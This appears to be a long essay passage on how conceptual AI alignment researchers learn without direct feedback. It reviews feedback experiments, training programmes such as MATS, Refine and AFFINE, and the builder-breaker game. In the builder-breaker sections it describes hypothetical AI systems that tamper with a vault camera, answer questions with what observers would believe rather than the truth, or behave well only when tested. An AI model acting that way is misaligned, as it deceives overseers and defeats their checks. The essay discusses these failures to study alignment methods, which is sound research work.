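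Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues (1992), in *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information*, compared types of feedback on 133 undergraduates who predicted how many games baseball teams would win. A week later, the students received one of four combinations of feedback or none, then did the task again. Every group that got task information outperformed the group that got no feedback. Students who learned only how they themselves had been judging did no better than students with no feedback, and adding such information to task information brought no further gain. But the groups rated their feedback as about equally helpful. Balzer, Hammer and colleagues (1994), in *Effects of cognitive feedback components, display format, and elaboration on performance*, repeated the experiment with 323 undergraduates and again found that task information was necessary. It made little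 difference whether the information came as numbers or graphs, or how elaborate it was.

In an earlier experiment, *Effect of Lens-Model and Outcome Feedback in a Social Judgment Analogue*, 96 people sorted drawings of human-like figures into categories that depended on four facial cues. Those who were given the formula connecting cues to categories knew significantly more about the task afterwards than those who were told only "right" or "wrong". The result is unsurprising, and it shows why this line of research is an awkward guide to alignment. The explanation works because the experimenter already knows the correct answer. Baseball statistics are public, and the experimenters made up the rule for the faces.

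A mentor in conceptual alignment research has no such formula. Some of what mentors say, like "you lean heavily on analogies with evolution", resembles the information about one's own judgments that did not help Balzer's students. Other comments, like "analogies with evolution usually mislead people here", resemble task information, but the mentor may be wrong, and students learn a mentor's errors as efficiently as the mentor's knowledge. Larrick and Feiler describe medical training as a great success of collective learning, since students start from thousands of past studies instead of rediscovering treatments on their own patients. They also mention that doctors accepted bloodletting for centuries.

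Comments on visible faults, such as a key word used in two senses, avoid this problem because the learner can check them against the draft. The cue experiments didn't study comments of that kind, so they aren't evidence either way. In a slightly more relevant study of skin diagnosis, residents diagnosed more accurately when they read a list of the visible features before looking at a photograph, but family practitioners and dermatologists were less accurate when they used the list. If research is similar, explicit checklists would help beginners most and might hinder people who already recognize the pattern.

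More feedback isn't always better. *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) pooled 607 effects and found an average improvement of 0.41 standard deviations, enough to move an average performer ahead of about two thirds of people who received no feedback. But feedback lowered performance in more than a third of cases, and neither sampling error nor the difference between praise and criticism explained this. *The Power of Feedback Revisited* (Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie, 2020) found a similar average of 0.48 standard deviations across 435 studies of students' learning. Teachers usually know the answers to the questions they set, so these averages are weak evidence about feedback from people who may share the learner's mistakes.

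### Feedback that comes late

Experiments on delayed feedback typically use a delay of five seconds, whereas feedback on research can take five years, about thirty million times as long. The experiments are still useful because they show which kind of learning depends on prompt feedback.

*Delayed feedback effects on rule-based and information-integration category learning* (Maddox, Ashby and Bohil, 2003) describes an experiment in which people learned to sort visual patterns into categories by trial and error. Some categories followed a rule that a person could state, such as "narrow stripes go in the first group". Others depended on combining two features in a way that is very hard to put into words, so people had to develop a feel for them. Feedback came either immediately or after 2.5, 5 or 10 seconds. Delay didn't affect accuracy on the rule-based categories, but it reduced accuracy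 on the ones that combined two features. With delayed feedback, more people tried to sort those by a verbal rule, which didn't suit the task.

An influential theory of category learning predicts that delayed feedback harms some kinds of learning more than others. In this theory, one system tests verbal rules and can keep them in mind until feedback arrives. Another links what a person has just seen and done to a reward signal in the brain, but it can make that link only within a few seconds. If this carried over to research, delay would do the most harm to taste, the quick sense of which ideas are promising, and relatively little harm to deliberate reasoning.

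Dunn, Newell and Kalish (2012), in *The Effect of Feedback Delay and Feedback Type on Perceptual Category Learning*, later replicated the finding that delayed feedback especially harms intuitive learning. They tested 130 students with a five-second delay, during which the screen showed a striped image much like the ones the students were learning. When they repeated the experiment with 80 students and the same delay, but showed a plain cross-hatched image instead, this effect disappeared. The similar image seems to have caused the harm by interfering with students' memory of the one they had just judged.

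Delayed feedback can also impair rule learning. In *Criterial Noise Effects on Rule-Based Category Learning* (Ell, Ing and Maddox, 2009), it did so only when people had a lot to hold in memory. Rule learners also need time to think after the feedback arrives. In *Disrupting feedback processing interferes with rule-based but not information-integration category learning* (Maddox, Ashby and colleagues, 2004), a memory task immediately after the feedback impaired their learning but had little effect on people learning intuitively.

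Another version of the experiment is closer to a researcher's situation. *Deferred feedback sharply dissociates implicit and explicit category learning*, by Smith, Boomer and colleagues, describes giving people feedback only after every six decisions, with all the successes grouped before the failures. Someone who had got four right heard four high tones followed by two low ones, but couldn't tell which two decisions were wrong. People learning by feel made no progress under these conditions, while those learning a simple rule did as well as usual. An author is in much the same position when a paper gets a cool reception and no one tells them which of its assumptions readers disbelieved.

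Critics replied that the rule involved one feature and the intuitive pattern two, so the second task may have been harder. In *The effect of deferring feedback on rule-based and information-integration category learning*, Edmunds, Carpenter and colleagues (2025) tested this in five experiments, each with roughly ninety students. They added a rule that used two features ("short, upright lines go in A, and everything else in B") and varied the images, using either plain lines or rectangles filled with dots. The table gives accuracy over the last 100 of 600 trials, and *d* is the loss in standard deviations.

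| What people had to learn | Images | Immediate feedback | Feedback after every six trials | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule with one feature | Dots | 85% | 84% | 0.14 |
| Intuitive pattern | Dots | 82% | 71% | 1.24 |
| Rule with two features | Lines | 82% | 74% | about 1.0 (calculated from the means) |
| Rule with two features | Dots | 76% | 72% | 0.48 |
| Intuitive pattern | Dots | 84% | 70% | 1.83 |
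| Rule with two features, repeated | Dots | 75% | 72% | 0.55 |
| Intuitive pattern, repeated | Dots | 82% | 70% | 1.58 |

In the remaining experiment, which used lines, deferred feedback lowered accuracy on the two-feature rule and the intuitive pattern by about the same amount. With dots, it lowered accuracy much more on the intuitive pattern than on the two-feature rule. Neither of the two smaller losses on the rule with dots was statistically significant by itself, but the fact that both were in the same direction suggests that deferred feedback did some harm. Edmunds and colleagues conclude that neither the two-system theory nor its critics can easily explain all of these results.

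The percentages probably understate the harm from deferred feedback, because they exclude people who never learned the task. In the experiment on the two-feature rule with lines, this exclusion removed 17 people from the deferred group and only 3 from the other.

So delay tends to harm explicit learning less if the rule is simple and the learner can remember what the feedback is about. The rules of good conceptual research are seldom that simple, but it is easier to help researchers remember. A researcher can write down today why an assumption seemed safe and read the note when evidence turns up three years later, which nobody in these experiments could do. Experiments with five-second delays can't show whether people who keep such notes learn more from late feedback.

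### Students who practise argument

Philosophy classes are the closest ordinary equivalent of training in conceptual research. Students analyse abstract arguments for months, and no one can tell them who was right on most of the big questions.

In 2018 Simon Cullen and colleagues reported on a Princeton seminar in which undergraduates spent a term diagramming philosophical arguments to show which claims supported which. The students practised constantly and got frequent feedback on their diagrams. Their scores on logical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test rose over the term by about 0.7 standard deviations more than a comparison group's. They also wrote better-argued essays than students who had not taken the seminar.

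This is a large gain by the standards of education research, and the skills involved are much closer to a threat modeller's than sorting striped patterns is. The study was quasi-experimental, meaning that students were not randomly assigned to the seminar, so those who took it may have differed from the comparison group in enthusiasm as well as in training. They also mapped arguments every week, which gave them more practice and more comments than other students, as well as a new technique, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the comments. Comparing the seminar with a version that had the same exercises but much rarer feedback would help separate these effects.

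The students received feedback on the structure of arguments. A teacher can say with some confidence that a diagram leaves out a premise or that a conclusion doesn't follow, and the test questions have an answer key. The gain is therefore good evidence that a term of practice with prompt comments can teach people to see how an argument fits together, but nobody measured whether the students got better at telling which philosophical claims are true.

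A philosophy degree has less intensive feedback but lasts far longer. Its graduates do well on reasoning tests, but this could just mean that good reasoners choose philosophy. In 2025 Michael Prinzing and Michael Vazquez examined this using records of more than 600,000 American college students. Future philosophy majors started out ahead. Even after the researchers adjusted for differences at entry, philosophy majors did better than other students on tests of verbal and logical reasoning, and on a questionnaire about habits of mind such as considering other points of view.

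The enormous sample removes nearly all the random noise from the comparison, but it doesn't reduce the bias. Adjusting for scores on an imperfect entry test removes only part of the philosophy students' head start. To use invented numbers, if they arrive half a standard deviation ahead in reasoning ability and 80% of the variation in entry scores reflects real ability, the adjustment removes 80% of their lead. The remaining tenth of a standard deviation looks like something they learned at college. Students who stay in philosophy may also be the ones who would have improved anyway, and the questionnaire relies on people's descriptions of their own open-mindedness.

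If some of the advantage is real, as seems fairly likely, it is evidence that people can learn from practice even when nobody can tell them whether their conclusions are true. Philosophy students spend years getting comments on essays whose conclusions nobody can verify, and they seem to reason somewhat better afterward on problems that do have answers. This fits the earlier amendment to the second premise, that feedback on coherence is available even where feedback on truth is missing. It is much weaker evidence that the same students would choose better research problems or notice a possibility missing from a threat model.

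None of these studies tested how feedback affects researchers over several years. Klayman's students worked for ten hours, Balzer's waited a week, and the Princeton seminar lasted a term. The philosophy majors studied for years, but nobody varied their feedback. A direct test would randomly assign new researchers to different kinds of feedback and compare the quality of their ideas five or ten years later. The experimenters could count publications or ask senior researchers for ratings, but if those researchers favour familiar ideas, the group that had learned to please them would score higher.

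## What training programmes for conceptual researchers have reported

Organisers of programmes that train conceptual alignment researchers have published case reports describing whom they admitted, what participants did and how it seemed to go. These reports are much weaker evidence than an experiment, since the programmes did not randomly assign newcomers to different kinds of feedback. But they concern people learning conceptual alignment research itself, and the organisers knew about the feedback problem and designed their programmes to address it.

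### Wentworth's exercises

In summer 2022 the alignment theorist John Wentworth trained a group within MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a programme that places newcomers with established researchers. In *MATS Models* (2022) he explains why he put them in teams of three, each with a theorist, an experimentalist and a "distillitator", who helps the others express their ideas and writes them up.

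Wentworth argues that the number of possible theories is enormous and nearly all of them are useless. The answer to a yes-or-no question rules out half the candidates at best, so picking one theory from a billion takes about thirty perfectly chosen questions. A good experiment can supply far more information than a yes-or-no answer, because observing a system may reveal things nobody asked about. But someone who experiments without a theory doesn't know where to look. Few people are good at both theory and experiment, so Wentworth paired specialists in each.

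For the third role he drew on Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to Wentworth, Soares thinks that turning a vague intuition into a theorem is work for at most two people, and that the second should only help the first to be clear. The helper asks for examples and repeats the argument back, but doesn't suggest solutions or point out flaws, because that can easily replace a half-formed idea with a different one. Theorists at this stage therefore learned whether another person could follow their idea, but deliberately got no feedback on whether it was right.

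Some exercises had answers that participants could check. Participants estimated how long each part of a computer program would take to run, and then ran it. A later group had to place a cup so that a metal ball rolling off a toy ramp would land in it, ideally on the first attempt. In other exercises, a partner gave feedback by complaining whenever an example was too abstract. The exercise on designing experiments relied heavily on Wentworth's comments to each group.

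Wentworth also had about fifteen people build a "game tree" of alignment, an exercise related to builder-breaker, by listing strategies, the ways they fail, possible patches and the ways the patches fail. He hoped they would notice which obstacles kept recurring. He expected them to find ontology identification, which is roughly the problem of matching human concepts to structures inside an AI system. He says that he, Paul Christiano and Scott Garrabrant had all converged on this problem by very different paths. Wentworth would therefore count it as progress if a participant reached the same problem, but a sceptic about ontology identification would see only a student who had come to agree with the teacher. Judgements of participants' progress depended more on Wentworth being right as the exercises got closer to alignment itself.

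*Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth*, by a participant named Rohan, describes a six-week version of the programme that Wentworth ran online in late 2022. The group met four days a week, usually for about an hour, for a total of roughly 24 hours of workshops. Rohan thought it was a very good experience and especially liked trying to define the boundary of an agent mathematically, but several exercises went badly. Rohan got almost nowhere with an experiment on a small image classifier. When asked to write alignment programs for an imaginary computer with unlimited speed, Rohan couldn't think how to begin, and so never ran into the obstacles that the task was meant to expose. Another participant reported struggling with the same exercises. These failures did at least show quickly and clearly what the learner couldn't yet do, and Rohan concluded that theory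 and writing were a better fit than experiments.

Wentworth replied that many exercises had needed more time and that he had mishandled one of them. When asked for a conjecture, many people gave a definition without claiming that anything followed from it. He wrote that he should have stressed that a conjecture assumes some properties and derives others. He could see this mistake without knowing whether any of the ideas were true, and his explanation would help a learner with every later conjecture.

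Nobody measured whether participants improved. Wentworth writes that participants reported getting a lot of value from doing each workshop once, but that he has no idea how often to repeat them or whether the skills last. The summer group had three weeks of training, but he thinks he would need about a year to produce researchers with a range of skills like his own. That year would include much more technical study and long attempts to solve famous open problems, such as the Collatz conjecture in number theory. Attempted proofs of such problems nearly always fail, but he expects working on them to teach people to look for feedback early.

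### Refine's zero out of five

Adam Shimi started Refine, a research incubator hosted by the alignment company Conjecture, because he thought newcomers to conceptual work faced a dilemma. According to Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), newcomers who start alone get hardly any feedback. The Alignment Forum provides little even to established researchers, and the main alternative is to ask researchers they know, but newcomers usually know none. Those who do find a mentor absorb the mentor's way of seeing the problem and then have trouble exploring a different one.

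Shimi's solution was to act as a generalist mentor who would comment on any approach without promoting an agenda. From August to October 2022, Refine paid five people to develop their own ideas. Shimi selected them first for resourcefulness, then for unusual ideas, and only then for understanding of alignment. Two already knew the field well, two had thought about it a lot by themselves, and one was fairly new to it.

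Participants were to spend two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on how alignment researchers reason, then ten weeks repeating a cycle in which they proposed an idea, discussed its assumptions and failings with Shimi, and either took it further or wrote it up and moved on. Shimi wanted to keep formal evaluation out of these conversations because he thought the anxiety of constant judgment was harmful. Five established researchers, including Byrnes, Hubinger and Wentworth, agreed to assess some of the work at the end.

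Refine aimed to create researchers with radically different agendas of their own. In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, published that November, Shimi reported that 0 out of 5 participants had met this aim. Two were pursuing their own projects, but these were not radically different from existing work. One was still developing a project, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one wanted more training first.

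Shimi could be this blunt because people can see whether an agenda resembles existing ones without knowing whether it is correct. But the group had only five people. A programme that produced an original agenda from one participant in ten, which would be an excellent record, would still produce none from a group of five 59% of the time (0.9⁵). By the usual 5% standard, zero out of five rules out only success rates above about 45%. Shimi also judged the result within weeks of the programme's end, and an original agenda may take years to develop.

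Shimi's other evidence was more favourable. All five participants said they would highly recommend Refine and that it had been more useful than whatever they would otherwise have done. Several outside researchers thought that the participants understood the alignment problem deeply by the end. Shimi adds in a footnote that some participants had already worked in alignment and that other researchers' comments were negative. He gave the praise extra weight because people in the field are so critical.

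That reasoning is sound up to a point. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers praise 30% of good work and 10% of bad work and criticise the rest. One favourable comment triples the odds that the work is good, while one unfavourable comment lowers them by only about a fifth. But five unfavourable comments would outweigh one favourable comment, and Shimi doesn't say how many of each there were.

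The participants published about 25 posts, or five each. Even if every post contained a separate idea, that would be far fewer than the 94 yes-or-no verdicts per habit in the earlier calculation. If they did get much better at judging ideas in three months, it was probably because of Shimi's explanations.

Shimi blamed the result on recruitment, selection and the programme itself. He had advertised on the websites and chat groups of the effective altruism and rationalist communities, which already supplied many alignment researchers, so he had no real chance of finding a linguist or a sociologist. He had also not selected strongly enough for four traits: wanting to start conceptual work immediately, tolerating the hardships of independent research, generating ideas, and updating after mistakes. He thought each participant needed to improve on at least one. The programme had consisted largely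 of discussing his own frameworks and commenting on ideas. He now thought it should have begun with explicit exercises, a tour of current research and a determined effort to find flaws in models of alignment.

These explanations are all plausible, but one run with five people can't show which is right. The last proposal also conflicts with Refine's purpose. If learners begin by studying what established researchers think, they may come to see the problem the same way, which Shimi had wanted to avoid. He planned no second group, partly because he had come to doubt the programme's aim. He argued that training new people leaves them to work out what solving alignment requires, and he preferred to work on that question himself.

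### A month without output

AFFINE is a seminar on aligning superintelligent AI. Its funding proposal, *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026), says participants will very likely produce nothing clearly promising, partly because the problem has "difficult feedback loops with reality". The organisers wanted people to understand the problem well enough to attempt it later.

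AFFINE brought thirty participants together in a Czech chateau from 28 April to 28 May 2026. The organisers looked for technical skill, concern about human extinction and an ability to work with others. They did not require knowledge of alignment. Visiting researchers gave talks and workshops, but participants learned mostly from one another, through an app on which they could offer to explain a topic. In their retrospective, the organisers argue that good mentors are scarce and that following one discourages independence. Teaching also brings feedback, since a listener's question can reveal that the teacher doesn't understand the topic, but a listener who is also a beginner will miss the mistakes that both of them make.

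The organisers told participants that nobody would judge them on output, but found that people did not believe this and tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted. The suspicion was reasonable, because the call for applications, AFFINE's *Superintelligence Alignment Seminar (1 month focused upskilling)*, had said that the ten or so most promising people would receive a year-long fellowship if funding allowed. One participant approved of a meeting halfway through the month at which the organisers told everyone to stop concentrating on presentable output. The organisers thought that what finally worked was saying plainly that the aim was ambitious theory, not anything people could make much headway on in a month.

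A month after the seminar, participants gave it an average of 9.1 out of 10 for how strongly they would recommend it. They rated its impact on their model of the alignment problem at 8.6, its long-term effect on their productivity at 8 and its effect on their mental state at 8.1. The organisers warn against taking these scores seriously. Their real aim was for people to think freely about the whole problem, without worrying about results. "We can't measure that," they write, but they believe they succeeded and cite the number of whiteboards people filled.

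The warning is justified, particularly for the 8.6 figure, because a participant who replaced a good model of the problem with a bad but fashionable one could honestly report a large impact.

AFFINE's organisers plan to give the next seminar, scheduled for January, a clearer mission and a curriculum that starts with the hard problems and the gaps in people's existing models. They also want fewer scheduled activities and a longer fellowship. They intend to study Wentworth's MATS training and test workshops on volunteers. They could learn more from even an informal test than from another round of satisfaction scores, if they decide beforehand what would count as improvement.

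### Research plans with marks out of 100

MATS graded conceptual work in its winter 2023–24 programme, which took 63 scholars from 429 applicants. Much of their research was empirical, but halfway through, every scholar had to submit a plan that identified a threat, explained how the research would reduce it, and proposed the work to be done. Ten former scholars marked the plans, giving up to 20 points for the threat model, 40 for the explanation and 40 for the proposed work. The median mark was 76 out of 100.

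A mark of this kind is a clear improvement on a question about enjoyment, because someone else assesses the scholar's work and the rubric shows which part was weak. A former scholar can probably tell whether a plan connects its threat to its experiments, but not whether the threat is real.

The marks also can't show improvement, because scholars submitted only one plan. MATS did ask them to rate themselves before and after, and their average rating of their own research taste rose by 1.35 points on a ten-point scale. Some people's ratings of their skills or knowledge fell, perhaps because they had realised how much they didn't know. Someone whose rating fell for that reason may have gained more than someone whose rating rose.

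### Satisfaction and selection

MATS scholars rated their likelihood of recommending the programme at 9.2 out of 10 on average, almost exactly AFFINE's figure, although MATS set deadlines and marked the work while AFFINE tried to persuade people to forget about output. Refine's participants were also unanimously positive about their programme, which its organiser judged to have failed at its main aim. If ratings are about equally high whatever a programme does, they are weak evidence of which method teaches better.

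There are good reasons for such uniformity. Participants spend weeks with interesting people who share their concerns, often at no cost, and may make friends and useful contacts. These benefits are worthwhile, but participants can get them without improving their judgment. In the baseball experiment by Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues, students rated the feedback that had not helped them about as highly as the feedback that had.

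Participants' later careers would be better evidence than ratings, but selective admission makes them hard to interpret. MATS accepted about 15% of its applicants. If the selectors' scores have a correlation of only 0.3 with later research ability, and both follow a bell curve, the people admitted will be nearly half a standard deviation above the average applicant in later ability even if the programme teaches them nothing. Refine has the same problem on a small scale. Outside researchers praised the participants' understanding, but the participants had some of it before they arrived.

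The organisers also cannot easily learn whom to admit. The alignment researcher Richard Ngo objected in a comment on AFFINE's proposal that choosing "decent team players" seemed a bad way to find amazing scientists. An organiser replied that they wanted to exclude only people who would block good conversation, and would keep disagreeable truth-seekers. Settling this disagreement would require judgements of people's later ideas, which are missing.

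Organisers therefore have the same difficulty as their students, because judging their teaching depends on judging their students' research. Even if they could judge that research reliably, comparing two curricula would take many cohorts, and Refine and AFFINE have each run once. Suppose that one curriculum turns 20% of participants into strong researchers and another turns 10%. By the formula used earlier for habits A and B, detecting the difference would take 196 participants per curriculum, or about seven seminars of AFFINE's size.

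Oversubscribed programmes could, however, create a control group. Bagiński and Roberts announced in *Applications open for the Online wing of the AFFINE Superintelligence Alignment Seminar* that AFFINE had attracted so many applicants that the organisers added a remote version. A programme with that many applicants could admit the clearly outstanding ones, choose among the next group by lottery, and later give the lottery's winners and losers the same test, such as finding known flaws in unfamiliar arguments. The lottery would remove the selection effect. The test would measure only part of the skill, but no programme has yet shown an improvement even in that part.

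### Exercises, mentors or freedom from judgment

The organisers' remedies address different defects in the feedback. Exercises and hole-poking, which Wentworth used and Shimi came to favour, give learners feedback sooner and more often, but learners may get better at the exercises without getting better at research. Johannes Mayer, who has tried to teach alignment research himself, wrote in a comment on AFFINE's proposal that his students kept avoiding the hard problem by turning to clearer ones, such as learning linear algebra, which may be difficult but has an obvious path. He thought that the organisers had no model of the skills needed when there is no obvious next step, or of how to teach them. In his opinion, Wentworth had got a lot right but had taught only a fraction of what is necessary. Exercises with known answers could easily become another way for students to avoid the hard problem.

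Mateusz Bagiński, who created AFFINE, replied that learners should first understand existing work because it shows which lines of thought fail and why. He wrote that the organisers would try hard to pass on the skills Mayer had in mind, but did not expect most people to acquire them.

Apprenticeship provides the richest explanations and remains common. Iliad's *Announcement* of its 2026 programmes describes a three-month summer fellowship of individual, mentored research. In MATS's winter 2023–24 programme, 38% of scholars called mentorship the most valuable part. But mentors pass on their own assumptions, and MATS reported that scholars can be reluctant to reveal problems to mentors, who also evaluate them for progression within the programme. As a result, the person best able to correct a weak idea may never hear it. MATS gave scholars a separate research manager to talk to, which helps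 with planning and morale but doesn't replace an expert's view of the idea.

Not judging participants makes it safer for them to show someone a confused idea. It also removes the pressure to choose a small problem with a presentable answer, a pressure that AFFINE's organisers think steers newcomers away from more important foundational work. But it doesn't by itself tell participants whether their ideas are right. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who worked on alignment for about seven years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, supported AFFINE but wanted more emphasis on how easily a plausible hypothesis can be wrong, and how quickly its author could have discovered this by trying to refute it. He wrote that because researchers can't get feedback from the world about superintelligent minds, they have to construct their own by reasoning.

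He also suggested giving participants full credit for presenting a basic question, their thinking so far, and the reasons the obvious answers are unsatisfactory. This would keep standards without rewarding premature results, because other people can check those reasons even when nobody knows the right answer. It seems better than grading results or grading nothing, though no programme has reported trying it.

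Programmes are beginning to combine these remedies. After its month of freedom, AFFINE plans to add builder-breaker workshops and a personal mentor for each participant. Organisers and critics broadly agree that these programmes are too short. Wentworth wanted a year, and Benson-Tilsen thinks that learning to approach the problem probably takes several, with "sparse but non-zero feedback". A programme of that length would give participants time to reread their early notes in light of later evidence and objections.

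## Critique and adversarial review as substitutes for feedback

The hypothetical threat modeller spent a month arguing that an AI model might behave well only when someone seems to be testing it, and finished with almost no evidence on whether this was true. Nobody could have supplied that evidence within a month, but a critic could have looked for a case where the argument fails, and would have found one or given up within an afternoon. This kind of critique is substitute feedback, a faster signal that the learner uses in place of evidence on whether the claim is true.

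Critique works best on broad claims. Anyone who proposes a way to train AI systems to be honest is making a claim about every system the training might produce. A critic can refute that claim by describing one possible system that does well in training and then lies, without having to build it. But no critic can check every possible system, so critique can't show that the proposal works.

### Builder and breaker

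The Alignment Research Center, which works on alignment theory, turned this kind of criticism into a game. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a round of the game in five steps.

1. The builder proposes a way of training an AI system.
2. The breaker describes a situation in which the training might fail, including how the system works inside.
3. The builder says what a well-behaved system would do in that situation.
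4. The breaker describes a badly behaved system that the same training could produce instead.
5. The builder can argue that the breaker's situation is implausible, usually by asking for more detail and looking for a contradiction, or that the training would produce the good system after all.

Whoever loses the argument has to try again, the breaker with another situation or the builder with another proposal. One person can play both parts. In *My research methodology*, Paul Christiano describes his own work as alternating between thinking of a plausible algorithm and a plausible story about how it fails.

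The breaker's scenario must be consistent with itself and with known facts, but it doesn't have to be likely. Christiano and colleagues chose this strict standard because they fear that a method suited to today's AI could stop working, with little warning, soon after AI systems overtake people. The standard also makes the game quick. Thinking of one way an algorithm could fail is often easier than working out how it would behave in practice, and the players can use extremely simple imaginary AI systems, because a method that always works must work on those too. The strict standard also helps learners, because people can often settle whether a scenario is possible even when they could argue for years about whether it is likely.

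The breaker also has to meet a standard. The Center was working on how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows, so the breaker had to show that the system understood the question, that its answer was plainly wrong, and that it knew the answer was wrong. A case that leaves people saying "maybe that's a mistake, we're not sure" doesn't count. This rule excludes some genuine failures, but it produces verdicts that both players accept.

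The players seldom spell everything out. The breaker first tries to defeat a whole family of proposals at once. If that doesn't work, the builder adds details, which gives the breaker more to attack. Both can leave gaps, as mathematicians do in informal proofs, as long as they could fill them on request. If a player can't fill one, Christiano and colleagues take it as a sign that the players have trusted their intuitions too far.

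In a later forum exchange, Christiano described the Center's daily work similarly. Its researchers wrote down specific ways an AI system might stay capable in unfamiliar circumstances, such as reasoning from a causal model of the world or continuing to learn by trial and error after release. Then they asked whether a given safety method would keep working too. They listed the cases where it would not, and concentrated on those that known techniques seemed least likely to fix.

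### The diamond in the vault

Christiano and colleagues illustrate the game with an AI system that guards a diamond by controlling the machinery of a vault. The system predicts what a camera in the vault would show after each of many possible sequences of actions, then carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. But some sequences would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would look just as good. A system that correctly predicts a faked video presumably has some internal record of the faking. The builder therefore wants to train a "reporter", an extra component that reads the system's internal workings and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

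The builder first proposes training the reporter on easy cases, where people can follow everything that happened and so know the right answers. The builder hopes the reporter will then also answer honestly in cases that people can't follow.

The breaker imagines a reporter that predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. In easy cases people believe the truth, so this reporter gives the same answers as an honest one. In a hard case, where the tampering would fool people, it answers that the diamond is safe.

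After this first counterexample, the learner knows that the training data give no reason to expect an honest reporter. More easy cases would not help, since both reporters would fit a million of them as well as they fit a hundred. The learner still doesn't know which reporter the training would produce, and Christiano and colleagues say that this isn't obvious.

The first repair is to add training cases that would fool an observer but for which someone knows the correct answers. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to trick the observers, and then supplies those answers. Suppose a person could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer who thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 finds nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer would now get the answer wrong in training, so the repair defeats the first counterexample.

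The breaker replies with a better imitator. This one predicts what an extremely thorough person would conclude after checking all one hundred weaknesses, so it catches weakness number 9 and does as well in training as the honest reporter. But the system guarding the vault might find an attack that relies on physics no human understands. The thorough person would see nothing wrong, so the imitator would again report that the diamond was safe.

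The second counterexample shows the learner, more generally, that a good enough imitation of people can give any answer that people can. The repair forced a bad reporter to imitate people better, but it didn't make imitation fail. So a better proposal must either extend what people understand or make training favour the honest reporter when both reporters score equally well.

The second repair tries the former by having people use AI assistants to learn new things about the world. The operator then stages attacks that no unaided person would recognise. Christiano and colleagues have a counterexample to this too. Learning enough this way might take far more computing power than training the vault's AI did, which would make the repair impractical.

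Two people could get this far in an afternoon. The learner has received three negative verdicts, one on the original proposal and one on each repair, all with explanations that don't depend on anyone's taste. For example, anyone can check that the imitator and the honest reporter agree on the easy cases. The learner has also seen the second idea fail for nearly the same reason as the first, a lesson that might carry over to the next proposal. Whether any real AI system would contain such an imitator remains unknown.

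### When the breaker is wrong

A story about how an AI system might fail is a small threat model, and like any threat model it can be wrong. Christiano was considering a method that searches for a model of the world that people can understand and that also predicts events well. In his failure story, an AI system predicted everything by simulating individual atoms, so the method produced many facts about atoms and nothing about the things people care about. The story turned out to be impossible, because the simulation would have had to include, in full detail, the computer running it.

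Christiano then tried a less extreme story, in which the AI system reasons about some things only roughly but uses concepts unlike human ones, and the original difficulty came back. A learner who accepted the first story would have believed something impossible, and one who stopped at the contradiction would have kept a proposal that Christiano thinks could fail. The fifth step of the game is therefore as important as the fourth. The example also suggests how to use the game on a threat model. A threat model claims only that something could happen, so finding a case in which the threat doesn't arise proves little, and the critic should look for a contradiction instead.

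Players may also disagree about how much a failure story matters. In the comments on *My research methodology*, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked Christiano about this using the example of iterated amplification, an earlier proposal in which AI assistants help people judge work that they couldn't judge alone. People had long ago raised a case that would be hard for it, translating between two languages using only people who know one of them. Christiano later started looking for another algorithm because of a failure story that Shah thought was largely a clearer and more general version of the same objection, so Shah asked what had changed.

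Christiano replied that he treats a failure story as plausible until somebody shows otherwise, and that he had probably always been able to tell one about amplification. He remembered discussing the translation case in about 2016. Even so, until the middle of 2017 he thought something like amplification might work without many big changes, partly because he hoped the method could handle the difficulty. The objection was raised early, but it took much longer to work out whether it was fatal.

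In the exchange about the Center's daily work, one participant made the more basic complaint that the method assumes away what may be the hardest task, turning a vague worry into a faithful concrete problem. People who only fix failures they can describe would keep producing strategies that ignore the ones they can't. Christiano answered that by "concrete" he meant giving examples of a difficulty and an account of where it would appear in a plan, not formalizing it. He compared the complaint to telling a cryptographer not to bother with a known attack because the real difficulty is that security is hard. He also argued that if many failures share a deeper cause, it should be visible in each of them.

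This is the Darwin objection again, and it has some force against the method as a way of doing research. But Christiano's position seems better as advice for beginners. They have many vague worries, most of them probably confused, and trying to turn a worry into a concrete case is one of the few quick ways to find out whether it is worth keeping.

### What it means when critics find nothing

An author can usually check whether a flaw that a critic points out is real, but can't check a critic's assurance that the work has no flaws. The commenter who invented Emma made this point in the discussion of Carlsmith's essay, after seeing language models fail to mention serious confusions in the commenter's own explanations.

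Carlsmith replied that, as long as the AI isn't deliberately withholding ideas, other fields have a similar problem. People might ask an AI to invent a better neural network design and confirm that it works, without ever learning which designs it overlooked. That is true, but they would still have a good design even if the AI missed the best one, whereas a safety argument that misses one consideration may be worthless.

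When critics find no flaw in a draft, that is still some evidence that it is sound, and the evidence is stronger the more likely they were to find a flaw. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of a learner's drafts contain a serious flaw and that each critic has a 50% chance of spotting it. The middle column of the table gives the probability that a draft is flawed after several critics have independently found nothing. The last column gives the same probability if 30% of the flawed drafts have a flaw that none of these critics could see, perhaps because they all learned the subject from the same people. Each critic still has a 50% chance of spotting the flaw in the other flawed drafts.

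| Critics who found nothing | Chance of a flaw, independent critics | Chance of a flaw, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 72% |
| 3 | 33% | 61% |
| 5 | 11% | 56% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 55% |

One clean review is weak evidence that a draft is sound, whether or not the critics share a blind spot. Ten clean reviews are nearly conclusive if the critics are independent, but if they share a blind spot, the probability that the draft is flawed never falls below about 55%, however many of them read it. The learner can't tell from the reviews which kind of critics they have, because both kinds have given clean reviews.

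A partial remedy is to test the reviewers. A learner could put three known errors into a draft and count how many a reviewer catches. If the reviewer misses two, their lack of objections to the rest of the draft is weak evidence that it is sound. However, this only measures how well the reviewer catches errors the learner already knows how to make, so it can't reveal a blind spot the two share.

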